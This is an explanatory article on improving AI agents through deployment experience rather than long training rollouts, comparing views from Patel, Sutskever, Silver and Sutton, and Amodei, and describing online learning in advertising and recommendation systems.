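# Learning from deployment experience as a substitute for long training rollouts

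## What learning from deployment means

Learning from deployment means improving an AI system through the work it does after its release. Deployment is the period in which a model does real work for users, inside or outside the company that made it. Today's systems gain most of their abilities before then. A developer trains a model, tests it, freezes its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) and puts it into service. Whether a model could keep learning after release has become a practical question with the spread of agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web search. Agents now take on work that would occupy a person for hours or days. Practising such long tasks before release is slow and expensive, so some researchers propose that agents should learn them on the job.

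### Training before release

Developers train agents mainly by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions followed by high reward more likely. The reward is a number that scores an attempt. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the whole procedure for the coding agent in its widely used code editor. Each round starts with a task, such as a bug report, and a copy of the relevant codebase inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that the developer can duplicate and discard. Cursor runs hundreds of thousands of these machines in a cluster and can start more than 500 a second. The model attempts the task several times from the same starting point. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including what the model saw, wrote and did, in order. A rollout is a trajectory that a developer generates for training, usually in a simulated environment like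 this one.

In symbols, the model receives a prompt x, takes actions a₁ to a_T, and gets back a response from its tools after each one, y₁ to y_T. It picks action i with probability π_θ(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁), where θ stands for the weights. This rule for choosing actions is the model's policy. At the end Cursor scores the result for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, and the algorithm compares the rollouts in the group with one another. If R_j is the reward of rollout j in a group of G, its advantage is

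A_j = R_j − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G.

The weight update makes each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote more likely if its rollout scored above average and less likely if it scored below, in proportion to the advantage. For example, if three of eight rollouts pass and earn 1 each, and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.375. The advantage is then +0.625 for tokens in the passing rollouts and −0.375 for tokens in the failures. The machines that generate rollouts then receive the new weights, and the cycle repeats with another task.

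Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a trajectory caused its outcome. The procedure above does little to solve it, because it reinforces a pointless detour in a passing rollout as much as the line that fixed the bug. These errors average out only over a great many rollouts.

It also matters which version of the model produced the data. Trajectories are on-policy if they come from the current version and off-policy if they come from an older or different one. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) explains that the mathematics behind the update assumes on-policy samples, so data become off-policy as soon as the weights change. Large training runs never quite meet this assumption, because one set of machines generates rollouts while another updates the weights. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), an account of a coding model from the company Cognition,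 lists the resulting mismatch among the most troublesome problems encountered.

All of this gets harder as the horizon grows, meaning the number of steps or hours a task runs before anyone knows its outcome. Suppose an agent spends an eight-hour working day moving a payments service to a new database, with the decisive test at the end. Eight rollouts take 64 machine-hours and return eight numbers, while the same 64 hours would cover 384 rollouts of a ten-minute bug fix. Long tasks also cost more money. On CursorBench 3.1, which consists of multi-file tasks from real sessions, Cursor lists an average of $0.55 and 37 steps per task for its own Composer 2.5, and $18.02 and 76 steps for Anthropic's Fable 5 at its most expensive setting. If the day's work took 2,000 steps, which is a plausible guess, a single attempt at the same rates per step would cost between about $30 and $470.

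Long rollouts also give the developer less training for the money. One reward has to cover 2,000 steps instead of 40. If the model succeeds on one attempt in fifty, about 85% of groups of eight rollouts will contain only failures. With a pass-or-fail reward, every rollout in those groups has an advantage of zero, so they produce no update. Pan and colleagues filter out tasks with little to teach, which saves computing time but doesn't help the model learn the hard task. The trainer also keeps updating the model during a rollout, so by late afternoon the morning's actions come from an outdated version. To limit this, Cursor loads new weights into rollouts that are still running. It also saves snapshots of unfinished rollouts because repeating them after a crash is so expensive. These measures extend the method to longer tasks but don't shorten the eight hours.

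### The loop through real work

Learning from deployment runs the same cycle on real work instead of in a simulator. The agent moves the database for a customer who needs it moved, and the customer accepts some changes, repairs others, and perhaps complains. A person or a program turns that reaction into a signal and uses it to change the system, which then goes back to work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop of this kind at Cursor. The company serves a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) to its users, converts their responses into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result and serves that. It learns from real users mainly because a developer can simulate a computer quite faithfully, but the person who supervises the agent is much harder to simulate, and a second model that plays the user introduces errors of its own.

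The deployment loop gives up the ability to retry from the same state. In a simulator, eight rollouts can start from one identical state, but at work the agent gets a single attempt, after which the codebase and the customer have both changed. Behdin and colleagues use a formalism that makes this explicit. They treat the environment as a function e: H × A → Δ(O), which takes everything that has happened so far (a history in H) and the agent's next action (in A) and gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe next (in O). Histories only get longer, so the agent can never go back to an earlier one and try something else. A learning rule, σ: H → Δ(Π), maps each history to a probability distribution over the policies available to the agent. Under the usual arrangement, which they call "train-then-fix", the developer stops applying σ at release, whereas the deployment loop continues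 to apply it.

A fixed policy still responds to its input, so a model with frozen weights can correct itself halfway through a conversation. Whether that counts as learning depends on whether a change in behavior is enough or the weights must change too.

### Where the learning persists

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by where adaptation happens. (By "trajectories" they mean the paths a system's behaviour follows over time, which they want evaluators to test, rather than records of single attempts.) Suppose our agent discovers, an hour into its task, that the customer's tests fail unless a certain cache server is running.

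At the first level, the discovery lasts only for the session. The failed test and its explanation remain in the model's context, the text it can process at once, so for the rest of the session the agent starts the server before testing. This is in-context learning, in which a model improves by using material in its current input, without any change to its weights. Multi-turn chat works this way, as do agents that alternate between reasoning and using tools.

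The second level adds a memory store, which holds notes, files or records outside the weights for the system to read in later sessions. The agent writes down that the cache server has to run first, and in the next day's session it either starts with that note in its context or finds it by searching. Pacchiardi and colleagues include the memory features of chat products at this level, along with agents' "skills", which are reusable instructions or pieces of code. The underlying model doesn't change, so if the note is removed, the agent will fail the same test again.

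At the third level, experience changes the model's parameters, chiefly its weights. Training on this episode and many like it might make the updated model generally more inclined to check which services a test suite needs, for any customer and without a note to consult. These changes have the widest effect and are the hardest to confine, because the model uses the same weights for everything else it does. Training a network on new material can destroy earlier skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

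One system can use all three levels at once, so an observer cannot tell just from seeing an agent improve where the improvement is stored. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and similar systems, suggests clearing the context, removing the records or restoring the old weights to see which of these makes the improvement disappear. If the agent still starts the cache server after someone has deleted its notes and opened a new session, the improvement is probably stored in the weights.

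Writers disagree on how much of this counts as learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a magazine article from early 2026, reserves the word for changes to the model's weights. On this view, praise during a chat teaches the model nothing, and a chatbot that seems to remember its user is only consulting a separate database. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as learning if it persists. A note that affects the system's behaviour a week later therefore qualifies, even though the weights are unchanged. Sampling many answers and choosing the most common one often gives a better answer, but the paper treats this as only extra computation because the system is the same afterwards.

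The second view suits long tasks better. The customer cares whether the agent repeats its mistake, and a note can prevent that. Continual learning is therefore a lasting change in an AI system's behaviour from experience it gains after release, wherever the change is stored. In-context learning is hard to classify because it lasts only as long as the session, which may be five minutes. But if a session runs from Monday to Friday, an agent that works out the build system on Monday and uses that knowledge all week has learned on the job in every sense relevant to that job.

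Writing things down is not enough either. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard for agents with memory stores: the gain from experience has to survive delay and interference from other material, remain open to revision when the world changes, and carry over to situations beyond the remembered one. The note about the cache server meets the first requirement if the agent can still find it among a thousand other notes. It fails the second if the agent keeps trying to start the server after the customer has retired it. A fair test also has to rule out other explanations for an improvement, such as a longer context window or more computing time per question.

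### Retraining, frequent updates and learning during the task

Companies and commentators use "learning from users" for at least three different practices, which run at very different speeds.

The slowest is periodic retraining. A developer collects sessions and reactions from users, selects some of them, and includes them in the training data for its next model. Users benefit, if at all, when that model comes out. Regular model replacement is normal in the industry in late 2026. Behdin and colleagues describe most providers of large language models as training on static datasets and releasing new models every few months, and Cognition's recent releases fit this pattern. It released SWE-1.7 on 8 July 2026, SWE-2 on 10 September (Cognition, *Introducing SWE-2*, 2026), and SWE-2.1 on 24 November (Cognition, *Introducing SWE-2.1*, 2026). SWE-2.1 scored 41.3 on FrontierCode 2.0, the company's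 test of coding quality, up from 24.1 for SWE-2.

A quick succession of better models does not prove that any of them learned from deployment. Cognition attributes its latest gains to reinforcement learning (RL) aimed at general intelligence and long tasks. It also says that both SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 were produced by RL on the same base model, Kimi K3, so SWE-2.1 apparently started from that base rather than from the model customers had been using. A company that retrains periodically may reuse data from one generation in the next without reusing the weights. User activity can also influence training indirectly, even when every rollout takes place in a simulator. Cursor, for example, chose the mix of training tasks for Composer 2 to reflect the most common uses of its product.

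The second practice is to update the same model every few hours. Cursor has done this with two products, Tab and the Composer agent. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Behdin and colleagues put its update cycle at one and a half to two hours. Cursor has updated Composer as often as every five hours. The cycles are short to keep the data on-policy or nearly so. The published accounts date from 2025 and early 2026, so they show that the method has worked in commercial products, but not that it is still in use in December. The practice was unusual enough at the time that the Transformer article described the weights of a frontier model as frozen once it is in use.

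Learning during the task is the fastest of the three, and products in 2026 offer it without changing the model's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe in-context learning and memory features as already in wide use, and weight changes after deployment as a research topic. Coding agents use both in-context learning and memory. Composer 2 and SWE-1.7 summarise their own work when the context fills up, then continue from the summary. Their developers trained them to do this well, so RL before release has improved their ability to carry lessons forward within a task. Programmers also keep files of standing instructions for their agents and revise these files as a project changes.

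Research on updating a model's weights during use is called test-time training. In TTRL, one method that Hou and colleagues review, the model samples several answers to a question without an answer key, treats the majority answer as correct, and uses agreement with it as the reward for an update. The model can therefore adjust its weights without a user's involvement, but even a large majority can be wrong, and the update then reinforces the mistake.

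An update can only use outcomes that have already occurred, so a longer task horizon delays learning however short the update cycle is. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, well within a five-hour cycle, and they expect the wait to grow as agents work alone for longer. For a task that lasts a month, the same cycle would produce about 140 newer versions of the model before the customer could judge the first version's work. The developer would then have to slow the updates or learn from data that are thoroughly off-policy.

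## The argument for learning on the job, and the argument that it is unnecessary

Learning from month-long tasks is slow anywhere, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that many of them can only be learned through real work. Patel (2025) came to the subject after spending more than a hundred hours working on small language-model tools for producing his show and struggling to get humanlike work out of them. He made the argument most fully in 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.

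### Patel's argument

The essay's reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. Models learn so little from each attempt that training works well only on tasks a developer can repeat many times in parallel from the same start. A checkable result is not enough.
2. Nobody can repeat the building of a business or a court case in this way.
3. The information an agent needs for such work appears only while someone is doing it.
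4. AI companies' models come across this information every day, and the companies discard it.
5. Once models can learn from it, most of their improvement will therefore come after release.

Patel calls a task "grindable" if a developer can repeat it like this. His main evidence is the slow progress of computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary websites and programs through the screen. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop, but Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand agents rehearsing the same purchase. For coding tasks, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a repository. Developers can also build replicas of websites, but this takes a great deal of labour.

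Patel's example supports a weaker claim than he makes. A shortage of repeatable practice seems to slow training down without stopping it. Patel himself names two other causes: models see less good visual data in training, and an hour of video fills about a million tokens of context. Computer use has also improved a good deal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* in February 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, had risen from perhaps 15% to 65–70% in about fifteen months.

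Repeatability is also a matter of degree. A trial happens once, but a model can draft the opening brief a thousand times while another model grades the drafts. A trading agent can practise on recorded prices, provided its orders would have been too small to move the market. But nobody can replay the responses of other people, such as an opposing lawyer, a jury, or a potential customer. In a business, most of the important outcomes depend on those responses and may take years to arrive. It is also impossible to rerun the company with one early decision changed to see whether that decision made the difference.

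Patel's best example of information that appears only at work is a small task from a biology laboratory. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) recalls a dinner with a biologist who had to judge whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher at the dinner replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model for it would be easy to train. Patel answers that it makes no sense to build a training pipeline for one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next task, when a working day contains a hundred such tasks. This is a good argument that agents need to learn at work, but it doesn't show that their weights have to change, since a model might manage with two dozen labelled slides in its context.

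AI companies do use some of their deployment experience. Developers select user sessions for training their next models, and Cursor has updated its products from user responses within hours. Patel therefore goes too far in saying that serving users, which by Patel's estimate takes 30–50% of an AI company's computing power, does almost nothing to improve the model. But companies mostly fail to use what is specific to one customer, such as how the organisation works or which mistakes the agent keeps making there. Patel points out that Cursor's Tab learns only which edits programmers accept, and learns this from all its users together.

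His conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the five steps leave out. The first is that skill at repeatable tasks won't carry over to unrepeatable ones, which Patel calls an open empirical question. The second is that a model can learn a lot from a single real case, although his own starting point suggests otherwise. If training takes thousands of attempts because each one teaches so little, one court case will teach almost nothing. Patel accepts this and treats continual learning and sample efficiency (how much a learner gains from each example) as deeply connected problems. He proposes to address them with self-distillation and rehearsal in simulations.

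The gains from learning on the job may also be limited. In December 2025 Patel expected the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from deployment, the next thousand less, and the millionth almost nothing that the others had missed. So far the big improvements have come before release, as with the recent gains that Cognition credits to reinforcement learning.

### Fast learners and streams of experience

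Patel wants to make better use of the experience that today's models already have, while Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, wants to build a better learner first. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the usual goal of an AI able to do every job at release is a mistake. Humans would fail that standard, he argued, because they start with a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they go. He would release something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", quick and eager but ignorant, and its deployment would include a period of trial and error as it learned to be a programmer or a doctor.

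Sutskever objects that current training produces models that generalise poorly. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. Developers make this worse when they take inspiration for new training environments from the tests they hope to do well on. To get more learning out of long rollouts, he suggests a value function, which estimates how well an attempt will turn out before it is finished. It could supply feedback sooner, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. He thinks this would make training more efficient, but he considers poor generalisation the deeper problem.

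His evidence that a much faster learner is possible is that people learn quickly, as when a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. He said he had ideas about the principle behind this but could not discuss them. His position therefore describes what a company should aim to release but gives outsiders little basis for judging whether it can.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers are using up the human-made data that could still improve a strong model, and that imitation cannot produce knowledge nobody has yet. David Silver led much of DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning. They propose that agents should instead learn from streams of experience that last for months or years, in which a step that is useless or even harmful today may pay off much later. They also argue that rewards should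 come from consequences, since a person who eats a cake can report whether it is good, while an expert who reads the recipe can only guess. For a goal such as getting fitter, a neural network would combine signals like heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the user's satisfaction would correct the mixture over time.

This deals with what to reward, but not with how long the reward takes to arrive. A company that uses monthly profit as its signal gets twelve numbers a year. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that trials of a new drug cannot finish overnight, and they think this delay might slow AI that improves itself. Their main recent example of success, DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, gets feedback much faster. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software. That software is about as repeatable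 as any environment, so AlphaProof is evidence for learning by trial and error but not for learning after release.

Behdin and colleagues argue that learning after release would be useful even if simulators were perfect on release day, because the world keeps changing. They list four sources of change. An agent's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. Conditions shift for outside reasons, such as the seasons or worn machinery. The people in charge revise their goals. Situations also arise that no finite training period could have included. In a small experiment with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed policy eventually fails, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance.

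Behdin and colleagues limit the claim to "measurable deployment", where the agent cannot reach the best possible policy but still receives a reliable reward signal. A draughts program that has solved the game falls outside the claim because it does not need to keep learning. A court case also falls outside it for most of its duration, because no reliable reward arrives until the verdict. The argument is strongest for frequent decisions that are scored quickly, while Patel's examples are rare and slow. Behdin and colleagues also accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning, and object mainly that people, rather than the agent, usually decide when it happens. That difference may not matter much to a customer who receives a better model every few months.

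### The case for leaving the weights alone

Amodei doubts that learning on the job is needed for most of AI's economic effect. In his February 2026 conversation with Patel, he argued that models can already generalise from broad training and learn within their context.

Amodei bases his view of generalisation on the history of language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on text from across the web and could do things nobody had specifically taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He argues that the many training environments are meant to provide breadth, so they don't need to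 cover every job. He says that skills already carry over substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, though he is a little uncertain about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

On this view, the inefficiency of training doesn't matter much. Patel, who states the opposing case fairly, estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans, but the developer pays for that training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The important thing for the user is how fast the model learns within a session. Language-processing researchers also once had a list of supposedly fundamental problems, and larger models solved most of them.

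Coding is Amodei's best evidence for learning in context. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's codebase, while an agent reads it into its context and starts work. Amodei says that unfamiliarity with the codebase is not one of the main complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He compares a million tokens of context to days of human learning, and says a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He describes longer contexts as an engineering problem of training models on them and then finding the memory to serve them.

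Patel replied that programmers are unusual in writing down nearly everything that matters about their work. He still employs people to choose clips from his transcripts, because models do the job at perhaps seven out of ten and he can't coach them to do better. Amodei answered that an agent with full control of a computer could study the old interviews, the edit history and the audience's reactions, and could question the staff. This reply is strong, because a lot of what people call tacit knowledge is recorded somewhere or can be explained by a colleague.

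Some skills may be impossible to convey in words. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, imagines a line of students who each pick up a saxophone for the first time, play one session, and leave notes for the next student. He doubts that any of them will learn to play, however long the line is. The analogy is a stronger objection to notes than to long contexts, because with a long context the same student would keep playing. It also assumes that each session starts from nothing, while a model trained on thousands of tasks is more like an experienced musician with an unfamiliar instrument. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* raises a related objection that applies to long contexts as well, arguing that more context won't help a model find the right idea if that idea is outside what the model can consider.

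Memory is the more practical difficulty. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context, but only 0.075 bits in its weights for each token of its training data, a ratio of about 35 million to one. If one worker goes through a million tokens a week, six months on the job comes to 26 million tokens, which would take up over eight terabytes. Newer designs compress this data, so that figure is closer to an upper bound. Patel thinks people also understand things by compressing them, since an employee remembers the lessons of a project and forgets most of its emails.

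Others would settle for less than Amodei's long contexts. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that AI may not need continual learning in the weights, just as aeroplanes did not need flapping wings, because large contexts, good retrieval and capable base models could be enough. According to *When Memories Get Good*, newer models are better at telling when a stored note is relevant, so ordinary note-taking should become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning is not a bottleneck for the current path of AI progress, and that solving it will eventually lead to a new type of AI.

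Coding agents in late 2026 do work lasting hours or days, mostly without changing their weights on the job, which supports Amodei's view in the case of software. It is still unclear how well the same approach will work for jobs where people don't write down what they do. Amodei claims only that it will get "a large fraction" of the way to the AI he has in mind, and Anthropic is also working on continual learning.

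### Rehearsal in self-built simulations

If AI could build good simulators of more activities, models would have less need to learn from real work. Patel expects this to happen for computer use. Once coding agents can build faithful replicas of Gmail, Slack and similar apps, a developer can run as many parallel attempts as it wants, and the agents get useful coding practice from building the replicas. Software is well suited to simulation because code determines what it does.

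He also has a more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming. An agent at work would write its own simulation of its situation, practise there, and update its weights based on what succeeded. He bases the idea on EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learns to predict a game and then plays dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, he says, it would probably beat a human beginner with the same amount of practice. A user of a future coding agent might type a command at the end of a session, and the agent would spend a large amount of computing power practising that user's kind of work. Silver and Sutton similarly describe a health assistant that predicts how a suggestion will affect its user's sleep and heart rate, plans with those predictions, and corrects them when the real results come in.

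Dreaming seems to reintroduce the simulator that Patel said nobody could build for a business, but the agent would build this one after seeing the particular business and could keep correcting it. That helps with facts such as prices and delivery times, but less with how a rival will react to a price cut, which the agent may observe only once. The agent also gets better at exploiting a simulation's flaws the more it practises in it.

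Sutton has since become more hostile to simulation. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an investor's introduction to an interview, reports that he and his former student Khurram Javed consider synthetic data "a big mistake". They hold that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so any approximation of it needs continual updating. This is an argument against training in a fixed simulator and then stopping, but a weaker one against dreaming, because fresh experience would keep correcting the agent's model.

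### Competence before experience

An agent can learn from deployment only if people are willing to use it. In a simulator, a model can fail forty-nine times out of fifty and affect only the developer. A customer who sees that failure rate will stop using the agent, which then gets no more experience to learn from. Agents therefore often get the least real practice on the tasks where they have the most to learn.

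Patel includes this condition in his account. Pre-training on text made models capable enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into agents. Reinforcement learning in simulators has made those agents able to orient themselves in an unfamiliar project and try another approach when the first one fails, which is enough to get them hired. He expects them to then learn on the job, starting with tasks close to those they trained on and moving on to tasks close to those. This view gives simulator training a lasting purpose, whereas in December 2025 he had called it pointless to drill models in office software if they would soon be able to learn on the job.

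Sutskever's 15-year-old faces the same condition. No hospital would let it learn medicine by unsupervised trial and error, so it would have to start with training, supervision or easier work. Behdin and colleagues likewise regard skills from simulation as a useful head start. In that case, deployment would extend simulated training to tasks too long or too specific to simulate, but would replace little of the earlier practice. The outward spread may also stall where no intermediate job exists. An agent can progress gradually from fixing bugs to maintaining a whole program, but there is no such gradual path to running an election campaign, and a candidate has little reason to hire an agent that has never worked on one.

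### The forecasts for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. Transformer linked this to a remark by Amodei in August 2025 that the problem might be less difficult than it seems. Others in the same article were more cautious. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away from a solution. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said that nobody had yet shown a system that collects its own training data from new experiences, works out what problem it faces and learns without overwriting what it knows.

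With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's forecast has not come true for learning in the weights. In May 2026 *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reported a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where AI lags furthest behind people. In August Patel was still arguing that models need more than notes passed from one session to the next. New companies have formed to work on the problem, including Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab and the start-up Engram. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. Someone who counts memory stores as continual learning could judge the year more favorably, but saying that they have solved the problem would still be an overstatement.

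Patel had forecast that AI companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. The second prediction looks sound so far. The first is hard to judge because people use the term for anything from keeping a notes file to updating the weights.

Two predictions are still unresolved. In February 2026 Amodei said there was "a good chance" that continual learning would be solved within one or two years, which means by early 2028 at the latest. Patel suggests that at the end of 2027 an agent might work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and, if the week went well, transfer what it had learned to the base model.

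## Advertising and recommendation systems that learn from live use

Online advertising and recommendation systems have learned from deployment for well over a decade. They choose which ad, video or product to show, and people's responses become training data within minutes or hours. Their engineers ran into two problems early that agents learning on the job also face. Some responses arrive late, and the system's choices determine which responses it receives.

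### One cycle of learning

When someone searches for running shoes, a model estimates the probability of a click for each candidate ad, and an auction combines these estimates with the advertisers' bids to pick the ads to show. The system logs the information used for each estimate. Ideally it also logs the probability with which it chose the ad, so that engineers can later correct for its showing some ads more often than others. The system then waits for a click. If one comes, a program matches it to the log entry and produces a training example with the label 1. Otherwise, the ad gets the label 0. The training program uses these examples to adjust the model's weights, then sends the new weights to the machines that answer searches, which use them to choose the next ads.

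Logistic regression is a simple model for this job. A list x describes one showing of an ad, with a 1 for every feature that is present (a search word, an advertiser, a country) and a 0 for the rest. A second list, w, holds a weight for each feature. The predicted probability of a click is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)),

where w·x is the sum of the weights of the features present. Once the label y arrives, the update is

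w ← w − η(p − y)x,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose three features are present and their weights add up to −2, so p is 11.9%. With η at 0.1, a click raises each of the three weights by 0.088, and the next prediction for the same ad is 15.0%. Without a click, each weight falls by 0.012 and the prediction drops to 11.5%. If people click 11.9% of the time, the rare large steps up and the frequent small steps down cancel out.

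*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt et al., 2013) describes how Google used this method for search ads. The model had billions of weights, made many billions of predictions a day, and trained on each example only once. The engineers compared each prediction with its label before training on it, so they could use all their data for both testing and training. They also gave each weight its own learning rate, which shrinks as the model sees more data relevant to that weight. The weight for a rare search word can therefore still change quickly after the weight for a common one has settled. Using separate learning rates reduced by 11.2% the chance that the model would rank a random unclicked ad above a random clicked one. In this business, a 1% reduction counts as large.

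### How fast a model goes stale

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) measured how the accuracy of a click model changes when it is no longer trained on new data. Facebook's engineers trained models on one day of data and tested them on the next six days. The predictions got worse as the models aged, and training daily instead of weekly reduced the error by about 1%.

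ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, later tested much shorter update intervals. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the first five days of a seven-day public ad dataset, then replayed the last two days as if they were live. They measured AUC, the chance (here in percent) that the model ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one. A model that stopped learning after day five scored about 79.43. Updating every five hours raised this to 79.66, every hour to 79.78, and every half hour to 79.80. Most of the gain came from continuing to learn at all, and moving from hourly to half-hourly updates added almost nothing. The benefit was much larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's own ad models, where online training improved AUC by 14–18% on each of seven days.

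Monolith's models take up several terabytes, so copying a whole model every few minutes would overload the network. Most of that space holds separate entries for individual users and items, and only a small share of them change in any minute. ByteDance sent out only the changed entries about once a minute, and updated the weights shared by all users once a day.

*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Kuaishou, a Chinese company whose short-video app Kwai handles billions of ad requests a day. The model predicts whether someone who clicks on an ad will go on to buy. It trains every hour, starting from the previous hour's checkpoint and using only the records that have come in since. One company's practice doesn't establish an industry norm, but Li and colleagues say that models of this kind need updates at least daily.

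### Late clicks and later purchases

A model that updates continuously has to train on an ad before everyone who will click on it has done so. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem at Twitter, where a click could come a minute, an hour or a day after the ad appeared. Even a five-minute delay in updates could seriously hurt performance, so Twitter entered every showing as a negative example at once and added it again as a positive if a click arrived.

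This makes ads look less popular than they are. If 1,000 showings lead to 100 clicks, the training data contain 1,000 negatives and 100 positives, which gives a click rate of 9.1% instead of 10%. The error is worse for a new campaign, because its negatives enter the data before most of its clicks. Since every positive also appears once as a false negative, a true click rate p shows up as b = p / (1 + p), so the true rate can be recovered as p = b / (1 − b). Ktena and colleagues compared several loss functions that correct for the false negatives. In live tests, the best of them earned 55% more revenue per thousand requests than the uncorrected version.

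Clicks often come within minutes, but an online shop may have to wait 30 days for a sale, according to Gao and Yang (2022), in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling*. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) added a second model that estimates how long buyers take, to help decide whether to count someone who hasn't bought yet as a non-buyer. Suppose 5% of people who click will eventually buy, after ten days on average, and the delays follow an exponential distribution. After two days, 82% of the eventual buyers have not bought yet, so someone who hasn't bought still has about a 4.1% chance of doing so. After 30 days the chance is about 0.3%, and labeling them a non-buyer is almost always correct.

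Kwai's system uses the same idea in a form suited to hourly training. The share of people who buy within a short window equals the share who buy within a long one, multiplied by the fraction of those buyers who act early. When 2% buy on the first day, the final rate is 4% if half of all buyers act that fast and 2.5% if four-fifths do. First-day data alone can't distinguish these cases. The system therefore trains its estimate of the final rate on recent clicks, and uses late purchases only to learn about delays. It also allows for changes in traffic, because when clicks double overnight, the next day's purchases include a higher share of quick ones even though nobody is buying faster. In a live comparison, the method raised revenue by 1.9% and purchases by 2.1%, and Kuaishou then adopted it for all traffic.

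### Training data shaped by the system itself

A recommender learns only how people respond to what it shows them. If it shows a video often, that video collects many clicks, and a simple update makes the model show it even more. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, addressed this problem at YouTube while training a recommender by reinforcement learning, with a reward summed over 4–10 hours of a user's activity. The data were off-policy because they came from earlier versions of the recommender and from other recommenders on the site.

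A small simulation shows the problem with training a new policy on an old policy's log without correcting for how often the old policy showed each item. There are ten items, and each item's reward equals its number, from 1 to 10. The old policy picks the worst items most often and the best one only once in 55 times. The new policy ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. It picks the best item 4.5% of the time and most often picks the mediocre items 5 and 6, at 13.6% each.

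The remedy is to multiply each update by an importance weight, π(a|s) / β(a|s), where π is the probability that the new policy would choose item a for a user in state s, and β is the probability that the old policy did. A choice that the old policy made 1% of the time and the new one would make 3% of the time gets a weight of 3. In the simulation, the corrected policy learns to pick item 10 every time. YouTube couldn't log β directly because it didn't control all the recommenders involved, so the engineers trained a second output of the network to estimate it.

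In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the top ranks. Users watched 0.53% more videos, though total viewing time didn't change significantly. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing a whole page of videos at once, increased viewing time by 0.85%. Very large weights let a few lucky clicks dominate the training, so the engineers capped the weights at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

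Reweighting the log can't correct for a video that the old policy never showed, because the log contains no response to it. The system therefore has to show some items partly to learn how users respond to them, just as Google had to show ads for which it had little data. Chen and colleagues let the system vary its choices among videos that the model already rated fairly highly, because they judged purely random choices too likely to produce inappropriate recommendations. When they did this for 5% of users and trained on the results, viewing time in that group rose by 0.07%.

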